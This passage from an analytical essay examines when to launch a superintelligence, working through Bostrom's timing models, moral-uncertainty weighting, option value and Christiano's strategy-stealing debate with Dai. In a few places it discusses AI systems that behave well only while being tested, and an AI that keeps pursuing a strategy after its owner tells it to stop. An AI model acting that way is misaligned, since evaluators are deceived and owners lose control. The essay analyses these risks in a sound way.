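| Rate of risk reduction, k | Fall in risk over a year | Risk at launch | Wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | None | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
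| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 11 months | 97% |

Both very fast and very slow progress favor an early launch, as Bostrom also finds. Fast research soon makes the risk low enough, while very slow research means that people die during the wait for almost no reduction in risk. Waits are longest when progress is between these extremes. An early launch date therefore doesn't show that the launch is safe. In the top row, the agent launches immediately because it has no good way to reduce a 50 per cent risk.

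### Which losses the agent counts

The two moral views can use the same formula, but they give very different advice because they put different losses into m. On the person-affecting view, m is the rate at which existing people die. On the impersonal view, individual deaths matter much less, because new people replace those who die and humanity's future continues. Only extinction and the loss of usable resources threaten that future. The results below are for k = 0.2 and a starting risk of 50 per cent.

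| Loss during the wait | Yearly rate, m | Risk at launch | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths of existing people | 2.5% | 11% | 7.5 years |
| Extinction from other causes (assumed rate) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 23 years |
| Galaxies moving out of reach, and nothing else | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in a billion | 101 years |

Even the wait in the last row is far shorter than ten million years. An agent that loses almost nothing by waiting would still have little reason to wait that long, because a century of steady progress would already have removed nearly all the risk. Very long waits make sense only if the risk falls very slowly and other dangers are smaller still.

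Agents who care mainly about their own survival will accept larger risks than humanity should. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch once the risk fell to 4.8 per cent, nearly ten times the figure in the second row. Better safety research can therefore backfire. If somebody publishes a technique that cuts the risk from 6 to 4 per cent, the government will launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait.

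### What the simple rule leaves out

The simple rule leaves out the value of life before the launch. Including it, as Bostrom's full formula does, lengthens the wait only slightly in the main example, from 7.5 to 7.7 years. The omission matters more when the danger is extreme. Under the simple rule, the agent should always launch eventually, however bad the odds, but under the full formula the agent should never launch if the risk stays above 97 per cent.

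A more serious problem is that both versions use a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future, since most people die old. A toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Using that rate, the wait in the main example grows from 7.5 years to about 13, and the risk at launch falls from 11 to 3.7 per cent. The correct wait is a little shorter than 13 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. This correction removes a good part of the model's case for launching soon, without any change in moral outlook.

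Better medicine would lengthen the wait again. If ordinary research cut the death rate from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent, the rule would give a wait of 18.5 years. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging treatments could justify a much longer postponement and calculates some cases, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are without superintelligence. Someone who thinks they are likely within a few decades has much less reason to hurry.

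The death rate also differs from person to person. By the simple rule, somebody who can expect ten more years should want a launch after two years, at a risk of 33 per cent. Somebody who can expect sixty should prefer to wait more than nine years, until the risk is below 8 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would bring the best date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposite view, that a life of about seventy years is already full and further years add little. He thinks people hold it mainly because old age now comes with illness and loneliness.

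### Discounting and caution

An agent may value benefits less the later they come. For a person promised 1,400 years of life, this discounting reduces the value of most of those years but barely changes the danger of dying soon, so it is a reason to wait longer. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the wait in the main example rises from 7.7 to 8.3 years.

The effect reverses if life after the launch would also be much better, because an impatient agent then wants the improvement to begin sooner. If life would be twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the wait from 7.6 to 5.8 years. Even an infinitely better life would shorten it only to 4.2 years, because the agent would still want to maximize the chance of reaching that life.

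Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, which makes them more cautious about gambling the life they have. With a degree of caution taken from studies of health choices, the 5.8 years become nearly 7. This probably overstates the effect, because the model applies caution to the risk of the launch but averages out the risk of dying during the wait, and a cautious person would dislike both risks.

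### Testing, and when to pause

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to vary, though assuming a fixed rate is convenient. Before anyone has built an AGI, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once one exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects several weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and much slower gains after that.

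Under the simple rule, this favors a pause that begins late and ends when progress slows. Suppose a finished system carries a 20 per cent risk, and research is reducing that risk at a rate of 1 a year. The agent should wait, because the risk is above the rule's threshold of 2.4 per cent. If the rate then drops permanently to 0.05, the threshold rises to 33 per cent and the agent should launch. In Bostrom's models, it is often best to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. The models also often favor moving faster beforehand, to reach the period when research is most productive sooner.

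That advice is risky if the expected burst of progress doesn't come. An agent that has hurried to build the system will have given up slower but more dependable progress, and its rivals may be close behind. As the previous section showed, a developer can't count on being free to pause when a pause would be most useful.

In Bostrom's last model, the agent no longer knows the risk exactly, and waiting regains the option value that the trustee's year had. The risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. The agent runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. The agent's estimate then drops to 24 per cent if the system passes and rises to 64 per cent if it fails.

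The best plan is then to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date. In the model, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes makes it safer, and it always increases the expected value. However, these tests can't reliably separate a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The model also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A system that could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasted would pass more often than its risk warranted, and the agent would launch too soon.

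### Did the patient agree to the surgery?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. He thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anybody launches a superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom's paper for never mentioning consent.

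The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, since a surgeon shouldn't operate on an unwilling patient however good the odds are. People may not have agreed to wait either, especially those who will die before the wait ends. But a majority that has chosen to wait can change its mind next year, which nobody can do after a failed launch. This is the usual reason to delay an irreversible choice, and it applies to collecting consent as well as evidence.

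Bostrom considers people's wish for others to live well. An old person may accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may accept an earlier one for a parent's, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That answer covers only people already alive. Häggström says he also cares about future generations, and that concern has no weight in the model.

In replies to critics, Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, although it may be part of a more complex moral view. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. He had planned to analyze the impersonal view too, but left it for later work because the paper was already long.

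Häggström expected this kind of defense and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. He has a point about the presentation. Although the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only on one moral view. His criticism doesn't affect the calculations, which show what follows if only existing people count.

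A little concern for future people would change the result considerably. In Bostrom's model, if the risk of extinction from launching starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best plan for existing people is to launch after 8.8 years, at a risk of 32 per cent. This gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future people, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 per cent. Near the best date, life expectancy changes slowly while the risk keeps falling, so existing people can make their descendants much safer by giving up a small share of their own life expectancy.

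### Would it be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people?

Bostrom notes that the model's risk could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One critic built an objection on this remark. If only life expectancy matters, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second plan monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the first plan even worse.

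Bostrom answered that the simple model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. People may also care about equality of outcomes, and the second plan would leave a few with enormously long lives and most with nothing.

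The first answer addresses the figure of 97 per cent but not the objection itself, which the critic also raised against the later models. Those models can still favor a launch at a risk of 32 per cent, and a plan to kill 32 per cent of people for the benefit of the others would also be monstrous. The point about equality shows that the two plans differ, but not that the shared gamble is acceptable. The reply to the critic therefore depends mostly on the distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance.

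Another objection is that death may not be the worst outcome. Readers of the paper pointed out that a superintelligence controlled by a few people, or with badly flawed aims, might keep others alive in misery. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable chance of failure for launching now would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everybody. If many people would survive in good conditions, the tolerable chance of wrong aims is higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

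### Harm that one does and harm that one allows

The models treat a death from old age during the wait and a death caused by the launch as equally bad. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On that view, a death caused by a failed launch is worse, because the agent has killed someone rather than allowed them to die of a disease it didn't cause.

The rule can include this belief as a weight. If a death caused by the launch counts w times as much as a death during the wait, the agent should launch when the risk falls to m/(m + k) divided by w. In the main example, a weight of 2 lowers this threshold from 11 to 5.6 per cent and lengthens the wait from 7.5 to 11 years. A weight of 10 lowers it to 1.1 per cent and lengthens the wait to 19 years. An agent that refused any risk of killing someone would never launch, but the same standard would also rule out building a bridge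 or approving a vaccine.

The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't always favor waiting, because it depends on who is acting. A company that launches a superintelligence does something to everybody else. A government that doesn't stop the company only allows the launch, and Bostrom described the choice this way when he wrote of allowing technological progress to continue. But a government that bans the technology also does something to people if the ban denies them a working cure they would otherwise have received.

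An agent's duties also affect whether it is responsible for what is lost while it waits. A passer-by who doesn't open a clinic has not harmed the patients who needed one. The trustee, however, accepted the donor's building on the understanding that it would use the building for the good of the town. It therefore bears some responsibility for what patients lose in a year without a clinic, even though it didn't make anyone ill.

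## What if the readings disagree about the cost of waiting?

How much the trustee owes patients who go a year without a clinic depends on what the donor wanted. If the donor wanted a clinic (reading A), a year's delay leaves people the donor meant to help without treatment. If the donor wanted an archive (reading B), the papers can stay in their boxes for another year without harm. The trustee can't know how much harm the delay does until it has waited long enough to learn which reading is right.

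A firm deciding when to invest has an easier problem than the trustee. If it doesn't know next year's price, it may not know how much profit it will lose by delaying, but it measures the loss in money whichever way the price moves. The trustee's two readings measure loss differently, and neither provides a way to convert one measure into the other.

### The trustee's year on each reading

Suppose a year's delay costs 80 on reading A and nothing on reading B. There is a 30 per cent chance of a foreclosure that leaves nothing of value, and otherwise the donor's letters settle the question at the end of the year. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 80 = −10 on reading A and 0.7 × 100 = 70 on reading B.

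| | Reading A (0.6) | Reading B (0.4) | Expected value | Expected value if B's stakes count 1.5 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert to a clinic now | 100 | −50 | 40 | 30 |
| Keep as an archive now | −50 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Wait a year | −10 | 70 | 22 | 36 |

In the first comparison, waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 70 = 22, so the trustee should convert the building now and get 40. That calculation treats a unit on reading A as equal to a unit on reading B.

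But the trustee might think that more is at stake if the donor wanted an archive, perhaps because a town can build a clinic elsewhere but can't replace lost papers. If the trustee multiplies every number in B's column by 1.5, waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 105 = 36, and converting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 75 = 30. The trustee should now wait, although the probabilities haven't changed.

Waiting is best when B's weight is between about 1.4 and 2. The trustee should open the clinic at once if the weight is lower, and commit to the archive at once if it is higher.

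The disagreement about delay makes the choice more sensitive to B's weight. If the year cost 48 on both readings, the same average cost, waiting would again be worth 22 at the original weight. Increasing B's weight to 1.5 would raise that only to 26.4, and the trustee should still not wait.

### Averaging over moral views

The table's expected values follow a rule that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They define choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average across theories, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each theory is:

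EC(option) = p₁ × CW₁(option) + p₂ × CW₂(option) + …

The agent should choose the option with the highest total. The argument for this rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and treating uncertainty about values differently would be arbitrary.

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. The trustee would then open the clinic however much was at stake on reading B. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule depends on how the agent divides up the theories. Suppose the trustee realizes that reading A covers two slightly different wishes, a clinic for the poor and a clinic for everybody, each with a probability of 0.3. Reading B, at 0.4, is now the most likely, so under this rule the trustee would keep the archive, although it is still 60 per cent sure that the donor wanted a clinic.

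The trustee could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. This avoids the problem of dividing up the theories. But in the example it never allows waiting, because under each reading the best option is to act on that reading immediately, and waiting only makes sense as a hedge.

MacAskill and colleagues defend such hedges with the case of Susan, who is unsure whether chimpanzee welfare matters. Two of her three options are each fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, and they argue she should take it.

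### Can the trustee compare the stakes?

Some philosophers think that numbers from different moral theories can't be compared. A theory can rank options and gambles between them, and its rankings of gambles show how large one difference is relative to another. But multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 1.5 leaves those rankings unchanged, so Reading B gives the trustee no reason to prefer a weight of 1.5 to a weight of 1.

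MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out comparisons that people often make and understand. For example, if Laura used to think that stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, she is comparing the stakes on two moral views.

One way to set the weights is to give every theory equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap in value between the best and worst options the same on each theory. In the trustee's table that gap is already 150 on both readings, so B's weight stays at 1 and the trustee should convert. When theories are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. For the trustee's three options, this gives B a weight of 0.98, and the trustee should still convert.

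They don't accept either method as an account of how theories compare when comparison is possible, because neither lets one theory have higher stakes overall. Suppose a world has 100 humans and 800 animals, and two views agree about the value of humans. One view gives animals no value, and the other values each animal half as much as a human. The natural comparison gives the humans a value of 100 on both views and adds 400 for the animals on the second. Equalizing the ranges cuts the humans' value to 20 on the second view, even though the two views agree about humans.

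Another approach is to use something that both theories value equally as the common unit. The trustee might decide that a saving for the town's general budget matters equally on both readings. But two theories can value several things equally, and the exchange rate between the theories can depend on which one is used as the unit.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a utilitarian, who counts every year of life equally, and a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had fewer years. Both think saving two 16-year-olds, each of whom would live nine more years, is twice as good as saving one. On one version of the prioritarian view, using that agreement to convert between the two views' units makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian ones. If the two people are 64, the same method makes it equal to nearly twice as many utilitarian units.

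MacAskill and colleagues favor a universal scale, on which every theory's judgments already have a place. They compare it to mass, which two physical theories can both describe even if they assign different masses to the same object. On this account, the trustee can treat B's correct weight as another uncertainty and average over the possible values. If weights of 1 and 1.5 are equally likely, the average is 1.25, and converting scores 35 to waiting's 29. The trustee should wait only if it thinks the higher weight is more than 75 per cent likely.

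A very large weight can strongly affect the average even if it is unlikely. If the trustee is 95 per cent sure that B's weight is 1 but allows a 5 per cent chance that it is 10, the average is 1.45 and the trustee should wait.

Brian Hedden gives a much more extreme example, in which the world's population could grow from 6 to 24 billion while average happiness halved. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, an agent should choose the larger population unless it is more than 99.9999999916 per cent sure that only the average matters.

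MacAskill and colleagues answer that nobody would accept this complaint about a factual risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had checked that possibility, it dominated any calculation about the test, but this didn't justify treating the end of the world as a smaller loss. MacAskill and colleagues accept that tiny chances of enormous stakes are a problem, but say the problem is one for decision theory in general.

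This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't help the trustee much. Physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, while the trustee has no similar way to tell whether the chance that B's weight is 10 is 5 per cent or 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the average would fall to 1.09 and converting would be the better choice.

The comparison is especially difficult for harm that an agent allows, which includes most of the harm done by waiting. Suppose that killing one person counts as −1,000 on ordinary morality and letting one die as −1. Somebody who comes to think that the two are equally bad could change the value of letting die to −1,000 or the value of killing to −1. MacAskill and colleagues point out that these two views can lead to very different decisions. If a trustee leaves patients to die during a year's delay, the first view treats this as being as bad as killing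 them is on ordinary morality, while the second treats it as no worse than letting them die is on ordinary morality.

### What is it worth to find out?

An agent can use expected choiceworthiness to work out how much to give up to learn more about what matters. MacAskill and colleagues use "moral information" to mean anything, including arguments and experiences, that should change an agent's confidence in a basic moral claim. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the agent's decision with the information, minus that of its decision without it.

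In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to spend. A malaria charity could use it to provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life. A campaign for better farm conditions could use it to keep 380 million hens out of cages for about a year each. She is 99 per cent sure that keeping hens out of cages has no moral value, but sees a 1 per cent chance that each hen's year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Its average value across both possibilities is 38,000, so without more information she should fund the malaria charity.

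Learning the truth would change her decision only if hens matter, which has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and she would then gain 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 1 per cent of that, or 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. If she had to pay for the information out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27 per cent of the budget on it.

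No amount of study will make her certain, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for less reliable evidence.

| Chance that the philosophical literature favors the right view | Most she should pay |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

At 70 per cent the literature is worthless to her, because she would fund the malaria charity whatever the findings were. The trustee has a similar threshold. In the original example, where waiting costs nothing, letters that identified the right reading only 60 per cent of the time would be worthless, because acting on them would bring the same 40 as converting at once.

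People can estimate how reliable their own research is by looking at how often it has changed their minds and how much those changes improved their decisions. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes may be a sign of overconfidence rather than learning. A trustee that changes its mind every month may not be getting closer to what the donor wanted.

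Their second example involves time instead of money, and the loss from delay depends on which view is right. Sophie could become a lawyer and help 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. She is 95 per cent sure that helping family matters a hundred times as much as helping strangers. Over a 40-year career, the lawyer's work is worth 660 units on either view. The charity work is worth 100 on the view that favors family and 10,000 on the impartial view.

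Without further study, she should become a lawyer. Perfect information would be worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467 units. Each year of study loses 16.5 units if the family view is right and 250 if the impartial view is right, or about 28 on average. She should therefore be willing to study for up to 467/28 years, or nearly 17. If she became more confident in the impartial view as she studied, the expected loss from each further year would rise, so she should keep reviewing whether to continue.

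These figures apply only if the agent has already settled how to compare the stakes. The head of the foundation assumes that a year of human life has the same value on both views of hens. If she gave half as much weight to the view that hens matter, the information would be worth about half as much. The agent needs this comparison to decide how much moral information to buy, so the information can't replace it.

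### Who will make the later choice?

Sophie expects to make her own decision after studying. When a whole civilization waits, other people will decide, and they may have different values.

One argument for preventing human extinction relies on later generations deciding well. People today don't know whether humanity's future will be good on balance. But if humanity survives, later generations can learn more and correct moral mistakes, and they could even end civilization if that proved best. Extinction would remove these options.

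Oswald-Drummond (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, objects that the people in control of a terrible future probably wouldn't stop it. If they were able and willing to reflect and act together for everybody's good, the future probably wouldn't have become so terrible. The option to correct mistakes is therefore least likely to exist in the futures where it's most needed.

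Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 20 per cent chance of a terrible one, worth −300. With no chance of correction, survival is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If later generations were certain to end a terrible future, survival would be worth 80, so the option to end it would be worth 60. But if they would end it only one time in twenty, survival is worth 23 and the option is worth 3. Wise deciders still exist in 81 per cent of all futures, but the option has lost 95 per cent of its value because they are mostly in good futures, where there is nothing to end.

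Oswald-Drummond concludes that some effort should go into making the future better if humanity survives, not that anyone should make extinction more likely. In the invented example, turning half of the terrible futures into good ones would raise the value of survival from 23 to 61.5. *Which World Gets Saved* makes the related point that saving the world may not be enough without considering which world one saves. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values and institutions might become locked in during this century, in which case humanity could survive but lose the chance to correct them.

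Oswald-Drummond quotes Lukas Gloor, who makes much the same objection but thinks option value still matters somewhat. Even careful and well-meaning descendants might still have serious harms to prevent, and they might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. Gloor thinks these reasons matter more for people who already give a reasonable probability to the view that a good future would be very valuable.

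A reader of Oswald-Drummond's essay commented that the argument from option value works best for a person whose own options stay open, and that even then the person might become selfish or corrupt. Humanity may reflect for a long time and still choose something this person finds horrifying. Another reader complained that the title invites people to dismiss option value in general, when the objection concerns only one argument about extinction.

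That complaint is reasonable, but the objection applies to any agent whose successor will make the choice. The trustee should ask who will hold the post next year, and whether the events that would make a good decision most important would also put the wrong person in charge. For example, if the main danger is a developer's plan for the site, and the developer could also choose the next trustee, the letters may arrive when nobody in office wants to read them.

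### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster AI development largely because it could bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. In an earlier online debate, he challenged the idea of delaying AI to preserve options. He argued that all actions are in some sense irreversible, so the idea amounts to a general rule in favor of delaying large changes. He asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution for this reason, and said that such a rule would have held back all kinds of social, material and moral progress.

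The reply in that debate was that people at the time couldn't have used the information they would have gained by waiting. If they could have, delaying might have been right. We can see now that the industrial revolution went well overall, but that doesn't show that caution beforehand would have been a mistake.

Barnett's challenge refutes a rule of delaying every large change. It is less effective against the calculation of option value, which favors delay only when what can be learned is worth more than what is lost by waiting. Eighteenth-century governments had little prospect of learning in advance what factories would do to society, and a country that waited would have let its neighbors industrialize first. Governments could also respond to many of the problems of industry as they appeared, such as by regulating working hours.

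Supporters of delaying AI think their case is different because researchers are still learning about AI and its effects may be permanent. They also argue that a 2 per cent better chance of an excellent future rather than a mediocre one matters far more than having that future ten years sooner. This conclusion follows easily from the impersonal view but not from the person-affecting view, since many people alive today would die during those ten years.

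Barnett notes that people rarely ask about the next few billion years outside debates about AI. That is a fair objection to anyone who applies the standard selectively, but it doesn't show that distant effects should have no weight. Leaving them out is also a decision about stakes, much like setting B's weight to zero in the trustee's table, which would lead the trustee to open the clinic immediately.

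Someone who shares Barnett's view could add that delay may be irreversible too. If advanced AI would develop better values than people have, a long pause might entrench human values that are worse. There is little evidence that AI would develop better values, but a pause preserves the option to decide later only if people can still end it once they have learned enough.

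## Can an agent gather influence now and settle its aims later?

A pause works only if everybody holds back, and most agents can't make their rivals do so. But an undecided agent can still compete for flexible influence, such as money, land, energy and political allies. These help with almost any aim, so the agent could gather them now and decide later how to use them.

The trustee can't convert the old building without choosing between the clinic and the archive, but it can mend the roof, raise money and win friends on the council, which would help with either. When the trustee faced foreclosure, decay and doubtful letters together, waiting was worth 36.5, less than the 40 from converting at once. If repairs stopped the decay and friends on the council cut the chance of foreclosure from 30 to 10 per cent, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 58 = 52.2. The trustee should then wait if these efforts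 cost less than about 12, although they wouldn't help the patients who need a clinic this year.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a world in which people control 99 per cent of all resources and an unaligned AI, one that doesn't share their aims, controls the other 1 per cent. Can people expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence over the future, even though they don't yet know what they want and the AI does?

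People can gather influence now and settle their aims later if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them as much flexible influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an AI that works for people can trade in the same way and put the profits in their account. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a person who is still undecided both need factories and power stations, and their plans differ only at the last step.

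The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a total fixed at 1. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so nobody has a built-in advantage.

Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows its opponents' strategy. If k = 100 and the coalition has 99 per cent of the players, it splits them into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing side. Each group follows the opponents' strategy, making any random choices independently. All 100 groups, including the opponents, are then the same size and use the same strategy, so by symmetry each can expect one hundredth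 of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

This guarantee is weaker for small majorities. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players can't get more than half of the total. A minority has no guarantee. In Taylor's example, players choose from a long list of actions, and those who pick the most popular one share everything. A majority can secretly agree on a random action, and an outsider choosing from a thousand actions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. An undecided agent can therefore rely on Taylor's result only if it and its allies already hold most of the resources.

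An agent that wants to copy its opponents' strategies needs to know what they are doing, and a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. Even a known strategy can be hard to copy, because the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. If a landowner gets rich from the oil under a field, a neighbor without oil can't do the same. Taylor leaves open how to adapt one agent's strategy to another's circumstances.

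Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it close enough to true to act on while looking for ways it could fail. He lists eleven such ways, and he thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build powerful AI that does what they want, which would leave them without AI to compete on their behalf.

Even a group that keeps its full share may not get what it wants, because flexible influence protects only the aims that the group can still achieve after it has decided. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated these questions with Christiano for years, pointed out in the comments on Christiano's essay that the plan also fails if time is of the essence. If somebody demolishes the old building and burns the papers, the trustee can't buy them back with the money it has raised.

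### What an undecided agent must protect

Unlike an AI with a fixed goal, which has a complete description of what it wants, an AI working for people who haven't decided what they want must keep them alive and able to think, because only they can tell it how to use the influence it gains. A rival could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complex infrastructure. He thinks people could, as a last resort, go into storage and have their AI revive them later, though most would hate a world in which that was necessary.

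A rival might change what people want instead of killing them. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects them to find this harder to accept than physical isolation from danger. Some aims may also be easier to spread than others. He imagines a world where a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, wins people over more easily than subtler values do. People with subtler values couldn't copy the strategy of spreading a simple ideology.

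This problem is particularly awkward for an agent that is waiting in order to learn. It can't treat every attempt to change its aims as an attack, as an agent with settled aims could, because some of those attempts may be good arguments that it wants to hear. If the trustee refuses to read any letters because some may be forged, it won't read the solicitor's either, so it has no reason to wait.

Undecided people may also find it harder to work together. Two AIs with precisely defined goals could merge their resources and pursue an explicit compromise, whereas people who don't know their goals have to agree on how to govern their shared resources. Christiano suggests a lottery for control of the combined resources. Holding the draw later would give the participants time to become wiser and to bargain before they knew who had won. He expects such arrangements to work best among people who trust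 each other or have similar preferences.

If the wait lasts longer than a lifetime, somebody else will make the choice. Christiano gives the example of a sixteenth-century noble. If the noble has very specific wishes for the distant future, it isn't clear how to act on them. If the noble thinks that later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, the noble only has to wait and prevent anything rash. Christiano worries much less about values changing from one generation to the next than about other kinds of change, because today's values came from many such changes. This reasoning doesn't help a trustee who has to carry out one donor's instruction.

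### The price of meeting present needs

People don't spend all their resources on the future. Suppose they hold 99 per cent of resources and invest a tenth of that in future influence, while a rival holds 1 per cent and invests all of it. Their investment is 9.9 per cent of all resources and the rival's is 1 per cent, so the rival ends up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9 per cent.

| Share of their resources that people invest | Rival's share of influence |
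| --- | --- |
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% |

Christiano, who rounds the 9 per cent to 10, calls this a one-time advantage. He is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow as fast as the rival's. If instead everyone earns 5 per cent a year, the rival reinvests all of it, and people reinvest only a tenth of what they earn and consume the rest, the rival's resources grow by 5 per cent a year and people's by 0.5 per cent. The rival then catches up after about 105 years. The size of the advantage therefore depends on whether people avoid spending their savings on later needs.

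A majority could take back some of the advantage by taxing savers, as Christiano suggests. In the one-time example, the tax would have to take about 90 per cent of the rival's savings to return its influence to 1 per cent. People would also need to be strong enough to collect it.

Dai called Christiano's treatment of this problem "too glib". If people would wish, after more thought, that they had cared more about the long term, then spending now loses them part of what they really wanted. Christiano agreed that people's neglect of the long term was worrying, particularly because they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI when it seemed like a good idea at the time.

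Gathering influence therefore doesn't remove the harm done during the wait, which is c in the trustee's formula. A trustee with a growing fund can either leave patients untreated or pay for their treatment and have less to spend later, a choice that a rival who doesn't care about patients never faces.

### Can an AI defer to people and still compete?

The plan needs an AI that gathers influence as skillfully as its rivals do but leaves people in control. Dai argued that these requirements conflict. People make mistakes, and an AI that defers to their present preferences will defer to their mistakes too. People may also fail to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. An AI pursuing its own fixed goal doesn't have these limits and can exploit people's errors.

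Christiano replied that he meant a broad instruction, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a preference like "Start a car company". An AI following that instruction could use everything it knew about which resources would prove valuable, even if its owner couldn't have identified them.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, like wanting to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow preferences were for a step in training, and that the finished AI would act on what its owner would prefer after reflection.

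This reply deals with part of the objection. The AI only has to recognize that its owner wants to keep options open and stay in control, which is much easier than predicting what the owner will finally decide, since nobody knows that yet.

The hard case is when an owner is frightened by the AI's strategy and tells it to stop. If the AI obeys, a less obedient rival may get ahead. If it continues because the owner would approve after reflection, the owner has lost control in the ordinary sense. Christiano expects that an AI that understands people well enough would be right on average when it chose not to defer. But its owner would have to trust that understanding without being able to check it.

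### How a reckless rival gains by risking everything

In 2026 Dai published a small game to show how the strategy-stealing assumption can fail even for agents who care only about outcomes. It has two players, A and B, and at most one of them can win. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If both lose, each gets 0.

A moves first. It can surrender, in which case B wins, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning, with a 40 per cent chance that both lose. It can also pass the button to B, which then has the same three options. If B passes too, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

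To find A's best move, we have to work backward from B's. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press if it gets the chance. That leaves A with these options:

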